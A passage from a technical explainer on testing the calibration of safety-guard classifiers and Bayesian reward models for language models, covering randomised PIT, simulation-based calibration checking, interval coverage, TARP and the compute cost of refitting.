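The tests in simulation-based inference use ranks or the closely related probability integral transform (PIT), which is the predicted cumulative probability at the observed value. For a continuous quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the PIT of a calibrated forecast is uniform between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no event needs an extra step because its cumulative probability jumps. If harmless is coded as 0 and harmful as 1, a guard that reports a 70% chance of harm has an unadjusted PIT of 0.3 when the case is harmless and 1 when it is harmful, with no other values possible.

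The randomised PIT spreads each outcome over its jump:

1. Take the reported probability of harm, p, and draw a random number V uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. If the prompt is harmless, the PIT is V × (1 − p), which lies between 0 and 1 − p.
3. If the prompt is harmful, the PIT is (1 − p) + V × p, which lies between 1 − p and 1.
4. Repeat for every test case and plot a histogram of the results.

For p = 0.7 and V = 0.5, the PIT is 0.15 if the prompt is harmless and 0.65 if it is harmful. When 70% of prompts with p = 0.7 are harmful, 30% of the PIT values spread evenly over the lowest 30% of the range and 70% over the rest, so the histogram is flat. If only half are harmful, the histogram is 1.67 times the flat height below 0.3 and 0.71 times that height above. A rank statistic is a sampled version of the PIT. The tester draws, say, 99 labels from the model's probability, counts how many fall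 below the real label, and breaks ties at random.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that for a yes-or-no event, the PIT is uniform if and only if the forecast is conditionally calibrated, meaning that the event has probability p among cases where the forecast is p. The proof shows that errors at different values of p can't cancel in the pooled histogram. If the true frequency among cases with forecast p is q, those cases create a step in the histogram at 1 − p, with height proportional to (q − p)/(p(1 − p)). Cases with a different forecast have their step in a different place, so the pooled histogram is flat only if every step is zero.

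A reliability diagram already checks conditional calibration, so a rank test adds no new criterion for a classifier that reports one probability per yes-or-no event. The rank test may still differ in power, the chance of detecting a real error. Suppose a guard reports about 50% for 1,000 prompts, and 55% of them are harmful. Comparing the total number of harmful prompts with the expected 500 detects the error about 89% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. A chi-squared test on a PIT histogram with ten bars detects it a little over half the time, and so does the simulation test for ECE with ten equal bins. Both have less power here because they also test for patterns of error that aren't present. A test on the randomised PIT has the further drawback that its p-value changes slightly with each new set of random numbers.

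The equivalence fails with three outcomes. In an example that Gneiting and Ranjan give, which one can read as a guard with the labels safe, borderline and unsafe, two forecasts occur equally often:

| Forecast (safe, borderline, unsafe) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% |

Both forecasts are wrong, but the PIT is uniform because each forecast creates a step at 0.5 and the two steps cancel. A reliability diagram for the borderline label alone would show the error, because only 25% of prompts with a 50% forecast are borderline.

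### ProbGuard and a risk nobody observes

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to predict, from the start of a language model's answer, the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. This probability is hidden, so they estimated it for training by having the language model continue the same opening 16 times and averaging a judge model's assessments of the results. The guard's input is the 50 most likely tokens (words or word fragments) at each step, weighted by their probabilities, so it can use likely words that didn't appear in the answer.

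ProbGuard was tested on three language models and three sets of prompts, after the first ten tokens of each answer. For Qwen3-8B on prompts from the PKU dataset, it had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an ECE of 0.0249. The best of 13 alternatives, a version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it is generated, had a Brier score of 0.1151 and an ECE of 0.0979. Across the nine combinations of model and prompt set, ProbGuard's Brier scores ranged from 0.0043 to 0.0690 and its ECEs from 0.0070 to 0.0989. According to the abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine, but a competitor, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE in one, 0.0942 against 0.0989.

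These Brier scores measure the distance to an average of 16 judgements, so they are not comparable with ordinary ones. A perfect forecaster of a 50% risk would score 0.25 against single labels but 0.0156 against such averages. Huang and colleagues also compared averages of 16 with averages of 128 for Qwen3-8B on PKU. The typical difference was 0.071, or 0.005 when squared, so noise in the targets accounts for roughly a third of ProbGuard's score of 0.0141.

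The comparison also favours ProbGuard because it learned to predict this judge's averages, while many of the alternatives learned to label text. The judge also makes mistakes. On PKU, it flagged 5.8% of harmless responses and caught 94.4% of harmful ones. At those rates, an opening with a true risk of 2% would have an average target of about 7.6%, and a guard that matched the target would appear calibrated while overstating the risk almost fourfold.

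ProbGuard reports one number for each opening, and an ECE against averages can miss errors in these numbers. Suppose a guard reports a risk of 0.5 for many openings, half with a true risk of 0.1 and half with a true risk of 0.9. The ECE is zero, but the counts of unsafe continuations out of 16 will cluster near 2 and 14 instead of 8, and their PIT histogram will pile up at both ends. The rank test therefore detects an error that ECE misses. The equivalence theorem doesn't apply here, because a count out of 16 has 17 possible values. If the guard instead reported a distribution with half its weight near 0.1 and half near 0.9, the histogram would be close to flat.

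## Computing rank statistics for a reward model

To test a reward model with ranks, the tester needs the true margin and random draws from the distribution the model outputs for it.

### From weather forecasts to Bayesian models

Weather forecasters used ranks first. A forecasting centre runs its weather model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run predicts tomorrow's temperature. With nine runs, the actual temperature can fall in any of ten positions, or ranks, from below all nine predictions to above all nine. If the runs reflect the real uncertainty, each rank should occur on about a tenth of days. The shape of a rank histogram indicates what is wrong with the forecasts, an observation Talts and colleagues took from two forecasting papers, by J. L. Anderson in 1996 and T. M. Hamill in 2001.

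Cook, Gelman and Rubin used a similar idea to check Bayesian software in 2006. They drew a true value from the prior, simulated data, fitted the model, and recorded the share of posterior draws below the truth. They then converted these shares to z-scores, which should follow a normal distribution. But if every draw lies above the truth, the share is 0 and the z-score is minus infinity. When Talts and colleagues tried the method on a linear regression that the statistical software Stan fits very accurately, the results indicated serious errors that didn't exist, partly because successive draws from Stan's sampler resemble one another.

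Their replacement, simulation-based calibration (SBC), keeps the count as a whole number and discards draws until the remaining ones are nearly independent. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) add "checking" to the name in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* because the procedure measures calibration but doesn't improve it.

### The algorithm and why it works

1. Draw true parameters θ* from the prior.
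2. Simulate a dataset y with θ* as the truth.
3. Run the fitting procedure on y and take L independent draws from the posterior it reports.
4. Choose a quantity f that turns the parameters into a single number, and count the draws for which f is lower than f(θ*). This count is the rank.
5. Repeat these steps N times and check whether the N ranks are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to L.

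Talts and colleagues prove that if the reported posterior is exact, each rank from 0 to L has probability 1/(L + 1). This holds for any prior, data model, L and quantity f, as long as two values of f never tie.

The reason is that nature could run the first two steps in the opposite order. Drawing a truth from the prior and then data from that truth produces the same mix of pairs as drawing the data first and then a truth from the posterior:

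p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y)

Among simulated cases with the same data, the true values follow the posterior for those data. An exact fitting procedure takes its L draws from the same posterior. The true value and the draws are then L + 1 independent values from one distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the L + 1 ranks.

### One rank by hand

The earlier example with a normal prior and normal noise can serve as a toy model of a reward margin d. The prior is N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and the tester's one noisy reading, y, follows N(d, 1). The prior and the reading are equally precise, so the correct posterior has a mean halfway between 0 and y and half the prior variance. This gives N(y/2, 1/2), with a standard deviation of about 0.71.

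Say the tester draws a true margin of 0.8 and the noise adds 0.6, giving a reading of 1.4. The posterior is then N(0.7, 1/2), and nine draws from it might be

−0.15, 0.91, 1.34, 0.42, 1.83, 0.63, 1.05, 0.13, 0.77

Five of them (−0.15, 0.42, 0.63, 0.13 and 0.77) are below 0.8, so the rank is 5 on a scale from 0 to 9. The exact PIT for this case is 0.56, and the rank divided by L gets closer to it as L grows.

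A single rank is almost no evidence of whether the software is correct. Talts and colleagues illustrate this with the same model, using a true value of 0 and an extreme but plausible reading of 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05, so the true value is about 1.5 standard deviations away. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 instead of 1 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, so the true value is only half a standard deviation away and the faulty program looks better. But over many simulations, the faulty program would put 97% of the true values in the middle half of its posterior, instead of the correct 50%.

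The paper gives the standard deviation of the correct posterior as 0.5, which is its variance. A program with the same error would produce 90% intervals that contain the truth only about three quarters of the time. A few hundred ranks would reveal the error, but a single case would not be enough.

### The procedure for a linear reward head

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common reward model is a language model with a small linear head as its last layer. Some recent designs train such heads separately. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), for example, first adapts a language model to preference data, then freezes it and fits five linear heads for different aspects of quality.

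A Bayesian head gives its weights θ a prior, usually a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. If x is the difference between the embeddings of responses A and B, the margin is θᵀx. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exact posterior for θ is not a standard distribution. Most methods use the Laplace approximation instead: find the weights θ̂ with the highest posterior density, and put a Gaussian there with the same curvature as the posterior. Its covariance is the inverse of

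H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the training comparisons, and pᵢ is the fitted probability for comparison i. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply this to a head of about 512 parameters after ordinary training, with no change to the training itself. Hahami and colleagues recommend a Bayesian last layer as one of two practical sources of reward uncertainty, but warn that its variance is useful only if it tracks what the model really doesn't know.

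The refitting test outlined earlier, which keeps the real responses and simulates only the preferences, takes these steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of all responses once and store the difference x for each pair. Set aside some pairs for testing.
2. Draw weights θ* from the prior.
3. For each training pair, compute the true margin θ*ᵀx and draw a label, with A preferred with probability sigmoid(θ*ᵀx).
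4. Fit the head to these labels, exactly as for real labels, to get θ̂ and H.
5. Take L draws of the weights from the Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.
6. For each test pair, compute the margin under every draw and count how many are below the true margin.
7. Return to step 2 with new weights, until there are N ranks for each test pair.

The tester doesn't need the draws for a margin. Under the Laplace approximation, the reported margin has mean θ̂ᵀx and variance xᵀH⁻¹x, so a standard normal table gives its PIT. Draws are necessary for quantities without a simple formula, such as the highest of several rewards.

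*Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter of the Stan user guide, notes that SBC requires the tester to write the model twice, once to simulate data and once to fit them. This means more work and more chances for error, but a mistake in one version will usually make it inconsistent with the other. A tester who reuses the training code to simulate labels is less likely to catch such mistakes.

With a linear head, it is easy to scale λ wrongly. Training code often averages the loss over the n comparisons, whereas H sums over them. If both use the same λ, the prior is n times more precise in the fit than in H. The fitted margins then shrink too far towards zero while their reported uncertainty stays small. With 10,000 comparisons, the effect could be large and would be visible in the ranks. The printed formulas in *RewardUQ* also contain this mismatch.

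SBC also finds subtler bugs. Modrák and colleagues describe three programs, adapted from a discussion among Stan users, for estimating proportions in increasing order. In one, an exponent was off by one. Its answers were biased, but not enough for an informal check to reveal the error. SBC detected it, and the corrected program passed.

The Laplace approximation can fail the test even without a bug. If a single margin has the prior N(0, 1) and ten raters all prefer A, the approximation centres on 1.63, but the exact posterior is skewed to the right and has a mean of 1.71. The true margin lies above the approximation's centre about 53% of the time. Talts and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, fitted with a method that relies on Laplace approximations. Low ranks were slightly too common, because small samples of a rare condition contain little information.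 They considered the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was 5.4%, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%. In preference data, the risk is greatest where raters nearly always agree and the prior does little to limit the margin.

### Choosing a prior that produces plausible raters

An unrealistic prior in step 2 can make the whole test irrelevant. The language model in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B, passes 2,048 numbers to the head. Suppose each number typically differs by about 1 between two responses. If every weight has a prior variance of 1, the margin has a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. The simulated raters would then prefer one response with a probability above 99% for 92% of pairs, whereas real raters disagree much more. Setting λ to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation to 1.4, and a margin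 of 1.4 corresponds to an 80% preference.

A developer may have chosen λ only because it gave the best accuracy, without considering what it implies about plausible rewards. The tester should therefore simulate some labels from the prior that λ implies before fitting anything, and check how often raters would agree. Simulating from a more realistic prior while fitting with the developer's λ would be a different test, which even exact computation can fail. Talts and colleagues showed this with a regression in which the simulation prior was ten times wider than the fitting prior.

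Changing both priors together keeps SBC valid but tests a different model from the one in use. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Simulation-based calibration*, suggests instead fitting the model to the real data first, then drawing the true values from that posterior. This concentrates the test on weights that could plausibly explain the real comparisons, but the ranks no longer have to be uniform. In the toy model, if the real reading was 2 and the tester draws new truths from N(1, 1/2), the correct 90% interval computed from each new reading contains the truth only 86% of the time.

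The tester can restore the guarantee by adding the simulated comparisons to the real ones in every refit. The posterior from the real data then acts as the prior for the simulated data, so the theorem applies again. For a linear head, this is exact only if the first posterior is exact. If the first posterior is a Laplace approximation, a test could fail because of the initial fit or the later ones.

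### Simulations, draws and quantities

The number of simulations, N, limits what the test can detect. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations for each bar of the histogram, so 500 simulations allow 25 bars. With 500 simulations, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulations in their simpler examples and 1,000 for the HIV model, which was slow to fit. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) used 1,000 simulated cases and 500 draws for each, which is typical of recent work.

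The number of draws, L, determines how precisely each rank locates the true value. L + 1 should be divisible by the number of bars so that each bar covers the same number of ranks. With 999 draws there are 1,000 possible ranks, and each of 25 bars covers 40. Modrák and colleagues advise keeping L and N at a similar order of magnitude when the compute budget is fixed. Draws from a Laplace approximation take almost no compute, so the refits are the main constraint. Methods that generate each draw from the previous one, such as Stan's, need thinning because correlated draws produce too many extreme ranks even when the posterior is correct.

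Ranking the individual weights of the head is possible but rarely useful, because no one will act on the value of a single weight and raters' choices may provide very little information about it. Margins for test pairs are closer to what a developer needs to know. Ranking them also tests the reported preference probabilities, because the sigmoid function preserves order. Modrák and colleagues prove that the same holds for any strictly increasing transformation. They also recommend ranking the likelihood of the whole dataset, which can reveal a fit that ignores some of its data.

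The test pairs should reflect how developers will use the reward model. If it will choose among 16 responses, the tester could rank the margin between the best and second-best response under the true weights, provided that they identify the top two separately under each draw's weights. Using the top two under θ* for every draw would break the theorem, because the true margin would always be positive, while some draws' margins would not. The tester could instead safely choose the two responses before the simulation begins. The tester should also include pairs unlike the training data, for which the head ought to report wide distributions.

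With 500 simulations and 1,000 test pairs, the tester gets 500,000 ranks, but those from the same simulation aren't independent because their margins all depend on the same true weights and the same fitted head. If the fit underestimates the weight on length, for example, it will misjudge many pairs with one long and one short answer. The tester can pool the ranks to look for large errors, but should judge any apparent error by how much the pooled result varies from one simulation to the next. Testing each pair separately avoids this problem, but running 1,000 tests creates many chances for a false alarm.

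Ties need separate treatment. Suppose the tester ranks the number of test pairs, out of ten, in which A has the higher reward. The true number is 6, and of 99 draws, 30 give a lower number and 25 give 6. Counting only the lower draws would give a rank of 30, and doing this every time would make low ranks too common even for an exact posterior. Modrák and colleagues instead choose the rank at random from the tied positions, here any whole number from 30 to 55. Margins almost never tie unless rounding makes two values equal or the responses have identical embeddings. With identical embeddings the margin is always zero, so random tie-breaking produces uniform ranks that carry no information.

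### What 500 refits cost

*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues that researchers should train reward models on stored embeddings to reduce the cost of research and make results easier to reproduce. SBC benefits even more than ordinary research because it requires hundreds of refits. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), 301 fits on embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 15 hours on a CPU, or about 3 minutes each. Those fits used a different estimator from the Bayesian head, but they give an idea of how long SBC would take.

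Full training takes far more compute. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that training its own reward models took 64 GPU-hours per epoch (one pass through the training data) at 8 billion parameters and 1,280 at 70 billion. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), found that training takes from a few GPU-hours to several thousand, and lists 8.5 to 317 for one process reward model.

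| What the tester refits | One fit | 500 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Small estimator on stored embeddings | 3 CPU-minutes | 25 CPU-hours |
| One process reward model from the survey | 8.5 to 317 GPU-hours | 4,250 to 158,500 GPU-hours |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 64 GPU-hours | 32,000 GPU-hours |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters | 1,280 GPU-hours | 640,000 GPU-hours |

The last figure is nearly 12 times the computing time for all the experiments in *RewardBench 2*. The refits can run in parallel, which finishes them sooner but doesn't reduce their cost.

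Some methods fall between these extremes. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), for example, applies the Laplace approximation to adapters inside the language model. Such methods need a training run for every simulated dataset, but each run takes less compute than full training.

Running SBC on only the head, with frozen embeddings, takes little compute, but it treats the embeddings as if they were fixed before anyone collected preferences. In ordinary training, and in the first stage of *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, the preference labels also shape the embeddings. If developers then fit a Bayesian head to the same comparisons, the labels influence the result twice, and the head's intervals may be too narrow. The test won't detect this, because it doesn't retrain the language model on the simulated labels. Using separate comparisons for the two stages would avoid the double use, though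 the head would still ignore uncertainty about the embeddings.

A tester can find large errors with only a few full training runs. Suppose a model reports standard deviations half as large as they should be, so that its 90% intervals contain the truth only 59% of the time. The tester could refit the model 20 times, check one test margin in each refit, and reject the model if five or more intervals miss the truth. This rule would catch the error 96% of the time and reject a correct model only 4% of the time. The post on Gelman's blog argues that even a single simulated dataset often exposes serious problems, because the estimates are far from the truth.

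### Reward models that learn from examples in the prompt

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, adapt a reward model to new preferences by changing the examples in its prompt, without refitting its weights. The model takes a set of example comparisons along with the pair of responses to judge, A and B, and infers from the examples what kind of response the rater prefers. It then outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that this rater prefers A. The difference between two learned scores sets the distribution's mean, and two further scores set how concentrated it is.

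This makes it practical to run thousands of SBC simulations. For each one, the tester draws a hidden reward function, uses it to label the example comparisons, gives them to the model, and ranks the true preference probability for a new pair among draws from the model's Beta distribution. However, the model's prior over raters comes from its training data, and nobody can write it down as a distribution to sample from. If the tester draws reward functions from a different distribution, the ranks can be uneven even when the model updates its prior correctly. A failed test would still show that the model is miscalibrated for the simulated raters.

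To measure what they call calibrated steerability, Hong and colleagues reverse a share of the example comparisons, from 0 to 100%, and check whether the model reverses its choices on the same share of new pairs. The average gap between the two shares fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64. But calibration doesn't require these shares to match. If 30% of a rater's labels are reversed at random, a calibrated model should give the usual choice a probability of 70%, so that choice would still be its best guess for every pair. The experiment also doesn't test the width of the Beta distribution.

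It is worth testing because the training loss reduces the weight on the prior as the number of examples grows. Starting from a uniform prior, one observed preference for A should give Beta(2, 1). With 8 examples and Hong and colleagues' preferred λ = 0.1, where λ is the weight on the prior, their theorem implies that the loss for a single preference is lowest at Beta(81, 1), the correct posterior after 80 unanimous preferences. Extending their calculation to a pair on which 70% of labels favour A gives Beta(57, 25), with a standard deviation of 0.05. Changing λ to 0.5 would raise the standard deviation to 0.11. A trained network may not reach these optimal values, but in this calculation the width depends on λ and the number of examples, whatever the labels are.

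### Why five ensemble members are too few

An ensemble of five reward models gives only five values to rank against, so the rank must be a whole number from 0 to 5. Even if the five were exact posterior draws, the range from the lowest to the highest would contain the true value only two thirds of the time. The tester could fit a normal distribution to the five values and compute a PIT, but this would test the normal approximation as well as the ensemble.

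More members won't help if their spread doesn't represent posterior uncertainty. Suppose every member is a linear head trained on the same comparisons with the same penalty towards zero. The loss has a single minimum, so all members trained to completion end up with the same weights, wherever they start. The reported uncertainty is then zero, and the true value is always above or below all of them.

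Some methods preserve differences between ensemble members by pulling each one towards its own random starting point. In the toy model, if member k starts at a random value aₖ from N(0, 1) and gives it the same weight as the reading y, its estimate is (y + aₖ)/2. The estimates have the correct mean of y/2, but their variance is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Adding independent noise from N(0, 1) to the reading for each member raises the variance to 1/2 and makes every estimate an exact posterior draw. This works for normal data, but nothing guarantees the right spread with deep networks and yes-or-no preferences, so the tester should treat the ensemble as an approximation and measure its error.

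### What researchers have tested so far

No published study applies SBC to a language-model reward model. The closest use of the full method is in Helzner (2026), *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, which studies how consistently a decision maker chooses the option with the highest expected utility. As in Bradley-Terry, larger differences in value make a choice more predictable. Helzner's model has separate parameters for the decision maker's beliefs, utilities and sensitivity to those differences. With 999 posterior draws, the ranks were consistent with uniformity for all three kinds of parameter.

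Helzner then fitted the model to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in insurance claims and gambling problems. These fits describe how language models make decisions and aren't used to score responses or train anything. They also had different priors for sensitivity, and 32 features per option instead of the 5 in the main simulation design, so the uniform ranks from that design may not hold for them.

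Work on reward models has relied on other evidence. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares its Bayesian process reward model with one that predicts quantiles, and reports a lower average Brier score (0.123 versus 0.167) and a lower ECE (0.126 versus 0.187). These measures test the central predictions, not the distribution around them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proves that its intervals approach the stated coverage as the calibration dataset grows, assuming that the model's quantiles converge to the true ones and that calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. Because the proof concerns unlimited data, it doesn't show how close a particular reward model is to the stated coverage.

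## Measuring the coverage of reported intervals

A rank records where the true value falls among posterior draws. A developer who reads that a margin lies between 0.4 and 2.4 with 90% probability has a more direct question: how often do such intervals contain the true margin? Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, call the answer the expected coverage:

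expected coverage at level c = average of 1[θ* lies in the reported region of level c]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The average runs over simulated cases, each with a true value θ* drawn from the prior and data generated from that value. If 90% regions contain the truth 90% of the time, the posterior is calibrated at that level. If they contain it less often, the posterior is overconfident. Hermans and colleagues call a posterior conservative when its coverage is at least the stated level, so a perfectly calibrated posterior is also conservative. Because coverage is an average, it guarantees nothing about any single interval.

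### Central intervals

A central 90% interval leaves out 5% of the posterior probability at each end.

1. Collect N test cases with known true values, as for SBC.
2. For each case, take L draws from the reported posterior and sort them.
3. Use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the draws as the ends of the interval.
4. Record whether the interval contains the true value.
5. Divide the number of hits by N, then repeat for other levels, for example from 5% to 95%.

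A tester who has already run SBC can skip most of this work and compute coverage from the ranks. With 999 draws, the true value lies inside the central 90% interval when its rank is between 50 and 949, which is 900 of the 1,000 possible ranks. If the posterior is Gaussian, the tester only has to check whether the true margin is within 1.645 reported standard deviations of the reported mean.

In the toy model from the previous section, the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. Suppose the software reports the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.35. Its 90% interval then extends 0.58 to either side of the mean, which is 0.82 correct standard deviations. A normal variable falls that close to its mean 59% of the time, so the interval's coverage is 59% instead of 90%.

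| Stated level | Coverage if the reported standard deviation is half the correct one | Coverage if it is double |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 82% |
| 80% | 48% | 99% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 67% | 99.99% |

An error of this size is realistic, because the shortcut *RewardUQ* takes with its Bayesian last layer can cause one at least as large.

### Highest-density regions

Many regions have 90% posterior probability, and the highest-density region is the smallest of them. It matches the central interval for a normal distribution but not for a skewed one. Suppose a process reward model outputs the distribution Beta(9, 1) for a partial solution's chance of success. The distribution's density increases across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the central 90% interval, which runs from 0.717 to 0.994, leaves out the most plausible values. The 90% highest-density region runs from 0.774 to 1.

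Hermans and colleagues compute these regions on a grid:

1. Evaluate the reported density at closely spaced values and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
2. Search for the threshold at which the grid cells with at least that density have a total probability of 90%.
3. Count a hit if the density at the true value is at or above the threshold.
4. Divide the number of hits by the number of test cases.

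The tester can use draws instead of the grid if they can evaluate the density at each draw. The true value lies in the 90% region when fewer than 90% of the draws have a higher density than it does. This comparison is easy to reverse by mistake. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, print an algorithm for highest-density coverage that counts the draws with a lower density. A calibrated posterior gives the same result either way, but for the toy model with half the correct standard deviation, the printed version would give 95% coverage at the 90% level, making the overconfident model look conservative.

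The tester also has to choose whether to test on the scale of the margin or of the share of raters who prefer A. A central interval for the margin converts directly into one for the share, because the sigmoid function preserves order. A highest-density region generally doesn't, because the sigmoid stretches some parts of the scale more than others and so changes which values have the highest density. Testing on either scale is valid, but the results can differ, so the tester should choose before seeing them.

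For counts, probably no range has a predicted probability of exactly 90%, so the tester should compare the observed coverage with the probability predicted for the range used, such as the 93% in the earlier example with 8 completions.

### Why coverage is a form of SBC

SBC lets the tester choose which quantity to rank. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) shows that highest-density coverage is SBC with the reported posterior density as the ranked quantity. Suppose that 30% of the draws have a lower density than the true value and 70% have a higher one. The true value then lies on the edge of the 70% highest-density region. If the ranks are uniform, the true value falls inside the 70% region in 70% of cases, and the same holds at every other level. A plot of coverage against level is therefore a cumulative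 plot of the density ranks.

The density depends on both the data and the parameters, but the SBC proof still holds because, for any one dataset, the tester applies the same density function to the true value and to all the draws.

Central intervals also correspond to a ranking by distance of the PIT from 0.5. This ranking treats original ranks of 20 and 979 the same, so central coverage shows how often the truth falls outside the interval, but not on which side. A reward model whose intervals mostly miss because it overrates A needs a different repair from one whose intervals miss equally often on both sides. A tester who stores the original ranks can compute the coverage later and still see the direction of the errors.

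### Rewards with several attributes

Some reward models score several attributes separately. Suppose such a model reports draws of two margins, helpfulness and harmlessness, for each pair of responses. Testing each margin alone can't detect an error in how the two vary together.

Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness margins each have a correct posterior standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 because most of the uncertainty in both comes from not knowing how raters treat long answers. The model reports the right standard deviations but treats the margins as independent. Its 90% intervals for each margin contain the true value 90% of the time. But if a developer trains on the sum of the two rewards, the correct standard deviation for the summed margin is 1.90, while the model implies 1.41, so its 90% intervals for the sum contain the true value only 78% of the time.

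A joint region for both margins can reveal this. The calculation is short if the posterior is Gaussian. The true pair m lies in the 90% highest-density region if (m − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − μ) is at most 4.61, where μ is the reported mean and Σ the reported covariance. But ensembles and many other methods supply draws without a density. Even when a density is available, computing the region on a grid with 100 steps for each of five attributes requires 10 billion cells.

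The method that Lemos and colleagues propose, TARP (tests of accuracy with random points), needs only draws and distances:

1. Rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1, so that an attribute with a wide range doesn't dominate the distances.
2. For a test case with known true margins, choose a reference point at random.
3. Draw n pairs of margins from the reported posterior, and compute the share f that lie closer to the reference point than the true pair does.
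4. Repeat for every test case, with a new reference point each time.
5. The coverage at level c is the share of cases in which f is below c.

Suppose the true pair, after rescaling, is 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.40 for harmlessness, and the reference point is (0.20, 0.70). The distance between them is 0.50. Five draws from the model might be

(0.50, 0.50), (0.70, 0.45), (0.55, 0.35), (0.65, 0.55), (0.62, 0.30)

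The five draws are at distances 0.36, 0.56, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.58 from the reference point. Three of these are smaller than the true pair's distance of 0.50, so f is 0.6. A circle centered on the reference point and passing through the true pair therefore contains 60% of the draws. TARP is thus another case of SBC, with distance to the reference point as the ranked quantity.

Lemos and colleagues tried TARP on normal distributions with up to 1,000 dimensions, and on a simplified astronomy problem with 256 unknown pixels. In the astronomy problem, 500 simulations with 1,000 draws each were enough to distinguish an exact sampler from a subtly biased one. Changing the distance measure made almost no difference. They also prove that a posterior must be exact if it has correct coverage for every possible way of placing the reference points. A real test uses only some placements, and these must depend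 on the data for the test to detect a model that ignores the data.

TARP curves look different from highest-density curves. In the one-dimensional toy model with half the correct standard deviation, and with reference points far away on either side, TARP coverage is 26% at the 10% level and 74% at the 90% level. The reported posterior is so narrow that the true value often lies beyond nearly all of the draws, which puts f close to 0 or 1. Highest-density coverage for the same model is too low at both levels, at 5% and 59%.

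In the example with helpfulness and harmlessness, the model's intervals are too narrow for the sum of the margins but too wide for the difference. A test that uses reference points in all directions mixes these two errors, which partly cancel in the combined curve. A developer who will train on the sum should therefore also test the sum directly.

### How often scientific methods are overconfident

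Hermans and colleagues measured the coverage of seven inference algorithms on seven simulators. One was an artificial problem with four random points. The others modelled particle collisions, an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes.

Two of the algorithms train a network once and can then return a posterior for any data. One network outputs the posterior directly, while the other learns to distinguish genuine pairs of parameters and data from shuffled pairs. The other five algorithms fit a posterior to one dataset at a time. Three train networks in rounds and concentrate each round of simulations on parameter values that look promising. The last two use forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the real data.

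The number of training simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. For the reusable networks, the researchers checked coverage on at least 5,000 new cases. The other algorithms had to repeat inference for every case, so the researchers tested them on only 300, which gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points for a coverage of 90%. Even so, evaluating one of these algorithms took around 2,800 CPU-days on average, compared with 200 for a reusable network, and some combinations needed too much computation to run.

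Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations and in the algorithms that fit one dataset at a time, although those are meant for use with few simulations. Using more simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest a reason why the algorithms that work in rounds are overconfident. If an early round wrongly rules out some parameter values, later rounds run few simulations there, and the mistake can grow. Averaging five networks raised coverage, but not always to the stated level.

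These results come from scientific simulators, not language models. The posteriors covered at most three parameters, and the simulator always described the data exactly, so all the overconfidence came from the computation. The contrast between the two kinds of algorithm still applies, because a trained process reward model that outputs a distribution resembles a reusable network, while refitting a Bayesian last layer for each simulated dataset resembles the slower algorithms.

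### Are conservative errors better?

Hermans and colleagues argue that when an approximate posterior is wrong, it is better for it to be too wide than too narrow. They compare one of each kind that a classifier can distinguish from the correct posterior equally easily, so both get the same score on a standard accuracy measure. But a physicist who uses the narrow one to rule out values for the mass of a dark matter particle may rule out the true value. With the wide one, the physicist only fails to rule out some wrong values.

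*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) bases its argument on Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute a theory but never verify it. An approximation that overstates certainty can lead researchers in the wrong direction by refuting a theory that the exact calculation would not have refuted, while one that understates certainty can only delay a refutation.

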